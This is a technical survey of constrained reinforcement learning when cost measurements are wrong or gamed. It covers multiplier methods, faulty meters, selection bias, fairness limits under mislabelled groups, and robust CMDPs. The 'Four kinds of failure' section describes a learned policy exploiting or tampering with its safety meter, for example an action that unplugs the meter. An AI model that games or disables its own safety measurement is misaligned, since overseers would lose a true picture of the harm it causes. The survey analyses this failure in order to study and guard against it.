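# Safety constraints whose measurement signal can be manipulated or gamed

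## How a measured cost constrains a policy, and how the measurement can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, it takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that may choose at random with fixed odds.

A single score is often not enough to specify what a designer wants. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick and should not run into people, and a designer who combines both aims in one reward has to decide in advance how many seconds a collision is worth. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argued in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning the weights in such a reward can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead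 writes a reward for the task, a separate cost for the harm, and a limit on the cost. The learner then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within the limit.

The cost number has to come from some source, such as a thermometer, a human rater or a trained model. The true cost is the harm that occurs, whether or not anyone records it. The measured cost is the number that reaches the learner. The safety channel is everything between the two (sensors, labels, raters, learned scores and the wires that carry them). Because the learner works only with the measured cost, that cost can stay within the limit in the training logs while the true cost is several times the permitted level.

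### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The formal object is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At time t the system is in a state s, the policy π picks an action a, and the step yields a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. With d as the cost limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

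The limit binds an expectation. A policy with rare, terrible episodes can pass if the rest of its behaviour is mild enough.

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, with cost averaged over time. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1. Action B has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on average cost is 0.2. If a policy plays A with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best permitted policy plays A 20% of the time.

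Learners rarely find that answer by inspection. The usual method turns the limit into a price: the learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, where the weight λ is the multiplier. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), the approach goes back to Altman's work of 1999. The multiplier starts at zero, rises while measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below:

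$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. In the example A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0, so the learner plays A while λ is under 1 and B while λ is over 1. Take η = 0.1. Each round of A adds 0.08 to λ and each round of B takes off 0.02. Starting from zero, the learner plays A thirteen times in a row, at five times the permitted cost, before λ passes 1. After that, four rounds of B pay for each round of A, λ hovers near 1, and the long-run share of A comes out at 20%.

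*Backward Value Functions* lists violation during training, as in the toy example's thirteen bad rounds, among the main problems of multiplier methods. Later variants add terms from control engineering to damp the overshoot. No fixed value of the multiplier λ produces the 20% mix. With λ fixed at 1.06, the learner always plays B, and at 0.98 it always plays A. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is general. If the multiplier keeps moving, the actions meet the limits in the long run and earn a reward within a small margin of the best possible, and this margin shrinks as η does. But if the process is stopped at some step, the policy at that moment is not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

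At λ = 1 the penalized objective, p − 1 × (p − 0.2), equals 0.2 for every p, which is also the reward of the best permitted policy. This match between the penalized problem and the original is called strong duality, and it is why a penalty can replace a limit. Paternain and colleagues proved that it holds for CMDPs whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the limits with room to spare, as B does in the example. Their proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs.

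These results hold for whatever cost function the learner receives, whether or not it tracks any harm. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that the signal accumulated between updates is an unbiased estimate of the constrained quantity. If the measurement underestimates harm, the signal can be an unbiased estimate of the measured cost but a biased estimate of the true cost.

### Where the cost number comes from

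In simulators, a rule usually determines the cost. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, assigns a cost when an agent runs into hazards, breaks a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with the wrong limb or leaves a permitted region. The simulator computes these costs exactly, so the measured cost equals the true cost if the rule captures what its designer meant by harm.

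In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a learned controller on the chillers of a university campus and of a large commercial building, with 24 limits on quantities such as temperature and water flow. The controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. But the temperature readings it depended on drifted away from their calibrated values over time, and jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

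When neither a rule nor an instrument captures the harm, people judge it. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show segments of behaviour to an evaluator, who marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A classifier trained on those labels then supplies the cost of each step. Their evaluator was a script with access to the true cost, so the experiments don't test the effect of human error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the cost limit as well as the cost function.

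A learned score can also replace a direct measurement of the event. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, takes both reward and cost from episodes generated by a learned world model. Language model developers train cost models on human judgments to score how harmful an output is.

### The same learner with a faulty meter

Now suppose the meter reads only half of A's cost. The learner's constraint becomes 0.5p ≤ 0.2, so it plays A 40% of the time, and the true cost is 0.4, twice the limit. The multiplier λ settles near 2, up from 1 when the meter was accurate, because half a unit of measured cost must now cancel one unit of reward. An engineer who watched only λ might conclude that the constraint was restricting the policy more than before.

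As the measured cost of A falls further, λ rises towards 5 and the share of A rises towards 100%. Once the measured cost drops below 0.2, even constant use of A satisfies the constraint, so λ falls to zero and the learner always plays A, at a true cost of 1.

False alarms restrict the learner more than safety requires. If the meter reads 0.1 for harmless B, the learner can play A at most one time in nine. If it reads 0.3 for B, every policy measures above the 0.2 limit, so none passes. The multiplier then keeps rising, because even B adds to it each round. A learner that uses the multiplier ends up always playing B, which is harmless but earns nothing. A system designed to act only when some policy passes cannot operate.

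The last row of the table is the worst case. A's measured cost is slightly lower than B's, and both are above the limit, so the rising penalty on measured cost pushes the learner towards A, the harmful action.

| Reading for A | Reading for B | Multiplier | Share of A | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 (correct) | hovers near 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | hovers near 2 | 40% | 0.4 |
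| 0.1 | 0 | falls to 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | hovers near 1.1 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.3 | rises without end | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | rises without end | 100% | 1 |

In practice, developers often cap the multiplier. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that make clinical decisions, caps its safety multiplier at 6 because the multiplier would otherwise grow large and destabilise training. It notes that the cap leaves no hard guarantee that the constraint holds. In the two-action problem, for example, a cap of 0.8 keeps λ below the value at which B beats A, so the learner plays A for ever even when the readings are correct.

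### How much harm an error can let through

Write C(π) for the true cost of a policy and Ĉ(π) for its measured cost. If the policy passes the measured constraint, then

$$C(\pi) = \hat C(\pi) + \big[C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big] \le d + \big[C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big].$$

True cost is at most the limit plus the measurement error at the chosen policy. The algebra is trivial, and most guarantees in this area are a way of bounding the bracket. If the meter under-reads by at most ε at any step, the discounted errors sum to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add a full unit of discounted cost. (An average limit of 0.2 per step corresponds to a discounted limit of 20, so the relative damage is the same as in the undiscounted case.)

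For the meter that halves A's cost, the error on A is 0.5. The learner plays A 40% of the time, so the bracket is 0.2 and the inequality gives a bound of 0.4, which equals the true cost. The cruder bound, which assumes the worst error at every step, is 0.7.

Measurement error threatens safety only when it makes the measured cost lower than the true cost. Under the labelling rule of Chirra and colleagues, the ideal learned cost errs only by calling some safe states unsafe, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The result requires an accurate evaluator and feedback on every state, and the bias makes policies overly conservative. When the researchers loosened the limit by a constant to compensate, performance improved, but the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

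A designer who knows ε can instead subtract it from the limit. In the two-action problem, an error of up to 0.1 means a working limit of 0.1. If the error can exceed 0.2, the working limit becomes negative, and not even B can meet it.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

The bracket applies to one policy, which the optimiser picked partly because of its meter reading. For example, action A might have a hundred versions, all with reward 1 and true cost 1, and the meter might read ninety-nine of them correctly and the hundredth as zero. A test on randomly chosen versions would give an average error of 0.01. But a learner that finds the hundredth version and always plays it would incur a true cost of 1 while the meter reads zero.

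Choosing the action with the lowest measured cost turns even unbiased noise into underestimation. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and each reading is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal odds. Each reading is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 0.45. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces violations during training to this effect. A learner that minimises a noisy estimate of future cost drifts towards states whose cost it has underestimated. The paper compares the estimates of two standard constrained methods with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes and finds the estimates consistently too low. The cost signal was sound in these experiments; the noise came from the learner's approximation of long-run cost. Related research on data-driven decisions calls this effect the winner's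 curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can occur even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how much a learned constraint's reliability at random points can differ from its reliability at the designs a solver returns. The proof covers one-shot problems in which the solver picks the best-scoring design that the constraint accepts. In the paper's construction, a design is a point (u, v) in the unit square, and it is safe when u + v is at most 1. The learned constraint ignores u, so its error at any point is exactly u. A standard statistical method then adds a safety margin large enough to cover the error at about 90% of random points. A margin of 0.9, for example, shrinks the accepted region to v ≤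 0.1. Every user wants v as high as possible, so the solver always returns a design with v = 0.1, and the user's preference for low or high u determines whether u is 0 or 1. The design is safe at u = 0 but unsafe at u = 1, where u + v is 1.1. If all users prefer high u, every returned design is unsafe, even though the margin still covers the error at about 90% of random points.

In experiments on models of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a city water network, a margin that covered roughly 90% of random inputs made little difference to how often the solver returned unsafe decisions. The rates were 49%, 37% and 51% without a margin, and 49%, 35% and 49% with it. In a further test on the reactor and the plant, coverage at the returned decisions fell as low as 17%.

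As a remedy, Thind and colleagues test the decisions the solver returns. They draw 300 fresh problems, check each returned decision against the true constraint, and accept a margin with a 12% risk target only if at most 19 decisions fail. None of the accepted margins they rechecked on new problems failed more than 5% of the time. The test requires a trusted channel, a measurement that neither an adversary nor the policy can alter, for at least a sample of cases. It must also be repeated for each new solver, which is a heavy requirement for a learner whose policy changes every round.

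Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a similar breakdown in sequential problems, for rewards rather than costs. In a traffic simulator, average speed tracks short commutes well as long as people drive normally. When a policy was trained to raise average speed, the correlation failed and commutes became worse than before. They also found that a proxy can differ from the real goal by arbitrarily large amounts in states that ordinary behaviour seldom reaches, which makes it hard to use a single ε for all states. Their remedy penalises a policy for departing from the states and actions of a familiar policy. They hold that using constraints shifts the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing constraints and weights.

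### Four kinds of failure

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure degrades under optimisation, which groups them by statistical mechanism. For a safety channel, it is more useful to ask who or what causes the error and whether that cause responds to the learner.

Random error, which includes noise, drift and miscalibration, would exist even if nobody were optimising anything. More data and recalibration help, but selection can still turn an error that looks harmless into a violation. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports a clear example from training vision-language models with an off-the-shelf harm scorer, in which the scorer's bias, rather than the chosen limit, determined how the multiplier behaved.

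An outside attacker can alter readings and time the false ones to do the most damage. Averaging doesn't protect against this, so a guarantee has to assume a bound on how much the attacker can alter. *TCRL* (2026), for instance, assumes that an adversary can perturb a policy's observations only within a fixed budget, and requires the worst-case cost to stay under the limit.

Strategic misreporting comes from people who supply the measurements and have a stake in the outcome. For example, a plant manager whose bonus depends on output may also log the leaks. The manager can misreport without technical access and will adapt to however the learner uses the log, so preventing misreporting depends on giving the manager a reason to report honestly, not on bounding sensor noise.

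The policy itself can also exploit the channel. It may drift toward harmful actions that the meter under-reads, like the hundredth version of A. Or it may tamper, which means acting on the measurement without changing the harm. Suppose the example also includes an action T that does what A does and unplugs the meter, so that its reward is 1, its true cost is 1 and its reading is 0. At any positive λ, the penalised reward is 1 − λ for A and 1 for T, so the penalty meant to discourage harm favours tampering instead. The learner settles on T and the multiplier falls to zero. Ordinary reward maximisation is enough to produce this, without any notion of deceit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated a policy's active manipulation of a measure as a separate category, judged the models in its experiments too weak for it, and warned that its findings might not carry over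 to models that were strong enough.

### What a guarantee can promise

A guarantee may cover safety, continued operation, or near-optimal reward. Safety means that true cost stays within the limit or exceeds it by no more than a stated amount. Continued operation means that some policy always remains available. Near-optimal reward is judged against the best policy that respects the true limit. Always using B is perfectly safe but earns no reward. The learner with the half-reading meter keeps running and earns 0.4, double the most that any policy within the true limit can earn, so its violation would look like good performance on a reward chart.

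A small robot-planning experiment in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows how these promises can fail. With exact distances to an obstacle and a boundary, the planner reached its goal safely. With noisy distances, or distances from a model trained on only half the workspace, it stalled short of the goal in front of areas it wrongly treated as unsafe. When the distances were exact but the planner's model had the robot's speed wrong, it planned a safe path but then clipped the obstacle.

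At each step, the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues discarded every action that broke a fixed rule or that it predicted would push a sensor past its limit, with an allowance for its own uncertainty. Some combinations of the managers' rules left no action at all. When no safe action remained, the controller handed the plant back to the older rule-based program, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. This kept the building cool but did not restore the safety guarantee, because the older program also broke the sensor limits where the managers had set them too tight.

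## Fairness limits enforced with wrong group labels

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely defaulters. To keep its mistakes from falling mainly on one race or sex, its designers may train it for accuracy with a separate limit on the rate at which it harms members of each protected group. Each person gets a single decision rather than a sequence of them, so the effect of a faulty safety measurement is easy to see. The limit is meant to protect the actual members of a group, but the harm rate is measured among the people whom the records place in that group.

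Records of group membership are often wrong. Survey respondents hide their religion or sexual orientation, census data go out of date, and companies guess race from photographs or income from postcodes. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a fairness limit enforced on the recorded groups protects the true groups, and how to train a classifier that meets the limit for the true groups.

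### What the recorded limit guarantees

Suppose a bank allows a program to flag at most 20% of any group of customers for a fraud check. The records list 100 customers in group A, and the program flags 20 of them. But 10 of the 100 belong to other groups, and 10 real members of A are listed elsewhere in the records. If the program flags none of the 10 outsiders and all 10 missing members, it flags 30% of the real members of A, although the rate calculated from the records is 20%.

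Random labelling errors can also hide a violation, because mixing the groups brings their recorded rates closer. If the program flags 30% of A and 10% of everyone else, and half the people recorded as A are not in A, the recorded rate for A is 20% and the program passes.

The general bound uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event E:

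$$TV(p,q)=\sup_{E}\,|p(E)-q(E)|.$$

The total variation (TV) distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let p be the distribution of features and outcomes among a group's true members, and p̂ the distribution among its recorded members. Being flagged by the program is one event, so its probability under p and p̂ can differ by at most TV(p, p̂). Wang and colleagues use the term "naive approach" for simply enforcing the limit on the recorded groups. They proved that if the distance is at most γ, a classifier that meets the limit on a recorded group exceeds it on the true group by at most γ, which is the smallest bound that holds in general.

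This bound holds for every classifier at once, so an optimiser can't find one that violates it, as it could with the average-case margins Thind and colleagues tested.

To use it, the bank needs a value for γ. Wang and colleagues showed that γ can be set to the share of true members whom the records misplace, provided the recorded group is the same size as the true one. In the example, the two sets of 100 have 90 people in common, so any count in one set differs by at most 10 from the same count in the other. The proof makes no assumption about which people the records misplace, so it covers targeted errors as well as random ones.

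The equal-size condition matters a lot for small groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers are in A, the other 900 are in B, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Ten members of A are then recorded as B and 90 members of B as A, so recorded A has 180 people, half of them from B. The records misplace only 10% of A's members, yet the distance can be as large as 0.5. The same counting argument extends to groups of any size, but γ must then be at least the share of a group's true members recorded elsewhere and at least the share of its recorded members who belong elsewhere.

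### Requiring the limit for every distribution in a ball

The naive bound only says how far the classifier may overshoot. To rule out the overshoot, Wang and colleagues used the fact that the true distribution, though unknown, lies within γ of the recorded one. All distributions within that distance form a total variation ball, which serves as the uncertainty set. Write h(x) = 1 if the program flags person x and 0 if it doesn't, and d for the limit. The distributionally robust constraint is

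$$\max_{q:\;TV(q,\hat p)\le\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[h]\;\le\; d.$$

The true group's distribution is one of the q's, so a classifier that meets the fairness limit for every q also meets it for the true group.

The worst q takes a share γ of the probability away from the people with the lowest cost and gives it to those with the highest. For small balls, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the result in closed form: the recorded average plus γ times the gap between the highest and lowest cost. (Its own radius is twice γ.) The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the general answer as a blend of the maximum loss and the average loss in the bad tail. For a cost of 0 or 1, the gap is 1, and the constraint becomes

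$$\text{recorded rate} + \gamma \le d.$$

With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 20%, the robust program lets the bank flag at most 10% of the customers recorded as A. Suppose there are 100 such customers, and the 10 most suspicious include 6 fraudsters and the next 10 include 3. The naive program flags 20 people and catches 9 fraudsters, while the robust one flags 10 and catches 6. The robust program therefore catches a third fewer fraudsters, even if the records are perfect.

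At γ = 0.2, the program cannot flag anyone recorded as a member of A. Above 0.2, it cannot flag anyone in any group, because the people it flags in other groups might be members of A who were recorded incorrectly. A program that flags nobody always satisfies the robust constraint, since changing group labels can't create a flag. The bank therefore always has a permitted program, but that program may be useless.

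Wrong labels can do more damage when the limit applies to a rate within part of a group, such as the true positive rate, which is the share of actual positives that a classifier identifies. Suppose the positives are high earners, a group of 100 has 20 of them, and the classifier identifies 16, a rate of 80%. If wrong labels swap 10 of those 16 for 10 high earners whom the classifier misses, the rate falls to 6 of 20, or 30%. Misplacing 10% of the group moves the rate by 50 points because the rate can change by as much as the misplaced share, γ, divided by the share of high earners.

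Wang and colleagues train under the robust constraint by alternating three updates. They adjust the classifier's parameters to reduce error and penalties, and they raise each group's multiplier while its constraint is violated. They also shift the weights on the training examples, which represent q, towards values that violate the constraint, while keeping q inside the ball.

Earlier researchers had developed parts of this approach. According to Wang and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues had applied distributionally robust training without group labels, and Lamy and colleagues had shown that tightening the tolerance is enough when there are only two groups. Wang and colleagues added the ball around each recorded group and a way to set its radius from a labelling error rate. Robust limits for policies that act over many steps require additional methods, because errors can build up from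 step to step.

### Soft group assignments

The ball leaves out much of what the bank may know. In the worked example, it allows for 10 missing members of A who were all flagged, even if the program flagged only 5 people outside recorded A. Wang and colleagues' other method uses such facts, and extends Kallus and colleagues' method for auditing finished classifiers.

The method needs a small auxiliary dataset that contains both true and recorded groups. From it, the designer estimates a table of the fraction of people recorded in each group k who belong to each true group j. The method then gives each person a soft assignment, which is a probability of belonging to each true group. These probabilities may depend on the recorded group, the actual outcome and the classifier's prediction. They must sum to 1 for each person, and their averages must match the table. The fairness limit must hold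 for the worst assignment that meets these conditions.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 recorded members, 10 of whom actually belong to the other group, and the program flags 20 people recorded in A and 5 recorded in B. At worst, all 25 are true members of A, so A's flag rate is at most 25%. The ball gives a looser bound of 30%. The table can also include known biases, such as respondents' tendency to choose a socially preferred answer.

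Wang and colleagues proved that an idealised algorithm for this problem comes as close as desired to the best permitted classifier. But it must solve a hard optimisation problem in every round, and it returns a random mixture of classifiers. The version they ran replaces the hard optimisation with a linear program and a single gradient step, and has no such proof.

### The experiments

The Adult dataset holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Wang and colleagues used three race groups (white, black and other) and let no group's true positive rate fall more than 5 points below the overall rate. The Credit dataset covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan and is used to predict default. For this dataset, they grouped people by three levels of education and limited both the true positive rate and the false positive rate,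 with a tolerance of 3 points. They assigned a random wrong group label to between 10% and 50% of people and repeated each run on ten random splits of the data.

With correct labels, enforcing the fairness limits barely raised the error rate. It went from 14.5% to 14.6% on Adult and stayed at 18.0% on Credit. Without the limits, the worst-off group was 2.3 points outside the tolerance on Adult and 2.6 on Credit. So nearly all the accuracy the robust methods lose comes from not knowing who belongs to which group.

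The naive classifier met its fairness limits on the recorded groups at every noise level, and its error rate stayed close to that of a classifier trained with true group labels. But its violations on the true groups grew as the group labels got worse, and monitoring accuracy and fairness on the recorded groups would not have detected this.

The table gives error rates for the robust methods, with the worst violation on the true groups in brackets, in percentage points. A negative violation means the group was within the tolerance.

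| Wrong labels | Adult, ball | Adult, soft assignments | Credit, ball | Credit, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% (+0.2) | 14.8% (−4.8) | 20.6% (−0.6) | 18.2% (0.0) |
| 20% | 20.0% (−4.5) | 15.7% (−4.8) | 20.9% (−0.8) | 18.2% (+0.4) |
| 30% | 21.6% (−4.4) | 15.8% (+0.2) | 21.2% (−0.6) | 19.8% (−2.5) |
| 40% | 20.9% (−1.9) | 18.8% (−1.6) | 21.0% (−1.7) | 21.3% (−2.8) |
| 50% | 21.9% (−3.0) | 21.8% (+0.4) | 21.1% (−1.5) | 21.1% (−1.4) |

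Wang and colleagues conclude that both methods satisfied the limits on average, and the results support this, since the few averages that exceed the limit do so by less than their standard errors. But some of those standard errors are large (1.9 points for the ball on Adult at 10% noise), so individual splits must have broken the limit. Soft assignments added far fewer mistakes at low noise. With half the labels wrong, that advantage disappeared, and on Adult both methods made about 72 more mistakes per thousand people than a classifier with true labels.

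The experiments also depart from the theory. The researchers set γ to the share of wrong labels, but most people in the Adult dataset are white, and randomly flipping labels among groups of unequal size breaks the equal-size condition. The small recorded groups therefore contained a larger share of people from other groups than γ allowed for. The limits still held on average, probably because real groups differ much less than in the assumed worst case.

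### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ball of distributions to AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Each group is now a pair, made up of the positive case's group and the negative case's group, and the same argument bounds the overshoot by γ. On Adult with half the group labels wrong, the largest gap between a group's AUC and the overall AUC was 0.032, compared with 0.077 without fairness constraints and about 0.037 for two fairness methods that trust the labels, so the gain from robustness itself was modest.

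Wu and colleagues also tried to estimate γ without a trusted dataset. They were training detectors of fake face images, where a generated face has no true sex to check. They used CLIP, an existing image-text model, to compare each picture with a phrase naming its recorded group and a phrase denying it, and counted the label as wrong if the denial fitted better. This gave γ = 0.02. When they tried values from 0.01 to 0.05, the detector was fairest at 0.02, which they took as confirmation. But the group labels in such data are also a model's guesses, so the check doesn't establish the true error rate.

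Methods that assume the group labels are correct remain vulnerable to errors in them. *FairSplit* (2026) reports the gap between groups in how often a classifier answered yes on photographs of celebrities. The gap was 52.8 without a fairness method. With one, it was 28.3 when 10% of the group labels were wrong and 53.1 when 30% were wrong. It was only 28.0 when 30% were missing instead, so wrong labels did far more damage than missing ones. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) reports that, with its method for compressing training data into a small synthetic set, the gap in error rates between groups rose from 15.7% to 38.5% when half the labels were wrong.

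Other researchers infer the groups from the data when there are no labels. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) bounds the resulting loss by the distance between the distributions of the inferred and true groups, much as the naive bound does. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) warns that errors in the inferred groups may limit the protection of the true groups, and leaves to future work constraints that account for this uncertainty.

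### Choosing γ against an adversary

In the Adult and Credit experiments, the researchers introduced the label errors themselves, so they knew how many there were. A bank would have to estimate γ from an audit, a census or a model's predictions. If its estimate is too low, the true rate can exceed the limit by the size of the shortfall. Suppose the bank sets γ at 0.1 but the true distance is 0.25. If it flags 10% of the recorded group, the true rate can reach 35%, which is 15 points above the 20% limit.

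An adversary can also concentrate false labels on one group. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an adversary that sees all the training data and can falsify the group label on any records it chooses, up to a share η of the total. To cover this, the radius γ of a group's ball must be η divided by the group's share of the population. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the population, false labels on 2% of all records can misplace 40% of the group, so it needs γ = 0.4.

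Celis and colleagues then built an example in which such protection makes classifiers far less accurate. The two groups are the same size, and the classifier must select from them at exactly equal rates under every distribution in the ball. Only classifiers that treat everyone alike meet this requirement, and they are wrong at least 1/2 − η of the time. When η is 1%, their error rate is at least 49%, compared with at most 2% for the researchers' own method on the same data. The adversary changes no labels in this example, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from guarding against changes it could have made.

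The method of Celis and colleagues rejects classifiers that select very few people from some group, because an adversary could greatly change such a group's measured selection rate by relabelling a few records. It assumes that the best fair classifier selects at least a known share λ of the whole population from each group. If a share η of records has false labels, the method's error is then within about 2η of the best possible. Its fairness ratio, the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest, falls short of a target τ by at most about 8ητ/(λ − 2η). With λ = 0.1 and a target of 0.8, the shortfall is at most about 0.07 when 0.1% of records have false labels. At 1%, the bound is 0.8, as large as the target itself, so fairness is not guaranteed. Celis and colleagues also proved that without this minimum share, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee of both accuracy and fairness,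 however small η is, unless the family of classifiers is very simple.

### When people change their reported group

People may also misreport their group on purpose. If they do so before the bank collects its training data, the proof of Wang and colleagues still holds, because it depends only on the number of false labels and the sizes of the groups, not on why the labels are false.

The guarantee can fail when people change their reported group in response to the finished classifier. If the classifier ignores the reported group, a new report changes no decision, and the guarantee lasts until the bank retrains on the new records. But in the Adult and Credit experiments, the recorded group was one of the classifier's inputs. Reporting a different group then changes a customer's score, and the classifier's inputs no longer follow the distribution it was trained on. The proof doesn't cover that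 change, but it can be repaired if the bank knows that at most a share ρ of any group will switch. The old and new distributions then differ by at most ρ, so a ball of radius γ + ρ is large enough for a fixed limit such as the bank's 20%.

But ρ depends on the classifier, which the bank chooses after it has fixed the ball. Research on strategic behaviour offers little help with applicants who misreport their group. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) assumes that people cannot change their group, and in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) they misreport other features to a classifier that doesn't use the group when it makes a prediction. In a simulation in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that ignored strategic behaviour raised the bar for advantaged groups to satisfy a fairness rule, which gave members of those groups a reason to game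 their features. If applicants could also choose which group to report, the higher bar would give them a reason to change that too, and the firm could not tell from error rates in old records how many would do it.

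## Cost limits that must hold for a whole set of models

A policy that acts over many steps, unlike a classifier that makes one decision about each person, changes the situations it will meet later, and its designer may not know exactly how. A warehouse robot trained in a simulator with dry floors may keep its expected collisions within the limit in simulation but exceed it on a wet floor. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer lists the models of the world that might be true and requires the policy to stay within the cost limit under all of them.

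### The worst model in a set

A model P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Write V_r(π, P) and V_c(π, P) for the expected discounted reward and cost of policy π when P is true. With an uncertainty set 𝒰 of models and a cost limit d, the robust CMDP is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U} V_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} V_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

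The model that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for the cost. The formula takes each worst case separately, even when no single model could produce both.

Most methods assume the set is rectangular. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the designer lists the possible next-state distributions for each state and action separately, and every combination of those choices counts as a model. If each of ten floor tiles may be dry or slippery, the set has 1,024 models. But if the tiles only become slippery together, just two of those models are realistic, and a policy that guards against all 1,024 will be too cautious. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the choices in different states independent but lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

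Rectangularity lets an algorithm compute the worst case by working backwards and finding the worst next step for each state and action separately. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which such step-by-step methods find optimal policies. Without any such structure, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. No efficient algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

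A common rectangular set is R-contamination. The designer has a nominal model P₀, such as the simulator, and allows any other distribution q to replace it with probability R:

$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\{(1-R)\,P_0(\cdot\,|\,s,a)+R\,q\;:\;q\text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

If V(x) is the worst-case future cost from state x, the worst q puts all its weight on the costliest state. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, give the resulting worst-case expectation:

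$$(1-R)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\,|\,s,a)\,V(s')+R\,\max_x V(x).$$

If R = 0.05, the nominal future cost is 2 and the costliest state has a cost of 20, the worst-case future cost is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9. A learner can estimate the first term from ordinary simulator runs, so it never has to run the bad models. The sets can also be total variation balls around each nominal distribution.

### A machine that needs inspections

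Multiplier methods rely on strong duality, which Paternain and colleagues proved for CMDPs with one known model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and two actions where strong duality fails for a set of models.

Their example is abstract, but it fits a machine that is either working or under inspection. Each working step earns a reward of 1. While the machine works, the policy can continue (action a₀) or request an inspection (action a₁). A request succeeds with probability q, and the designer knows only that q lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of inspection, the machine returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, so total discounted time is 2. The policy must guarantee a discounted inspection time of at least 0.1, so the discounted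 time without inspection can be at most 1.9.

If the policy requests an inspection with probability x at each working step, then

$$\text{working time}=\frac{4}{2+xq},\qquad \text{inspection time}=\frac{2xq}{2+xq}.$$

Working time is lowest when requests succeed often (q = 0.75), so the guaranteed working time is 16/(8 + 3x). Inspection time is lowest when requests seldom succeed (q = 0.25), so the guaranteed inspection time is 2x/(8 + x).

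| Policy | Guaranteed inspection time | Guaranteed working time |
|---|---|---|
| Never request (x = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Request 42% of the time (x = 8/19) | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always request (x = 1) | 0.222 | 1.455 |

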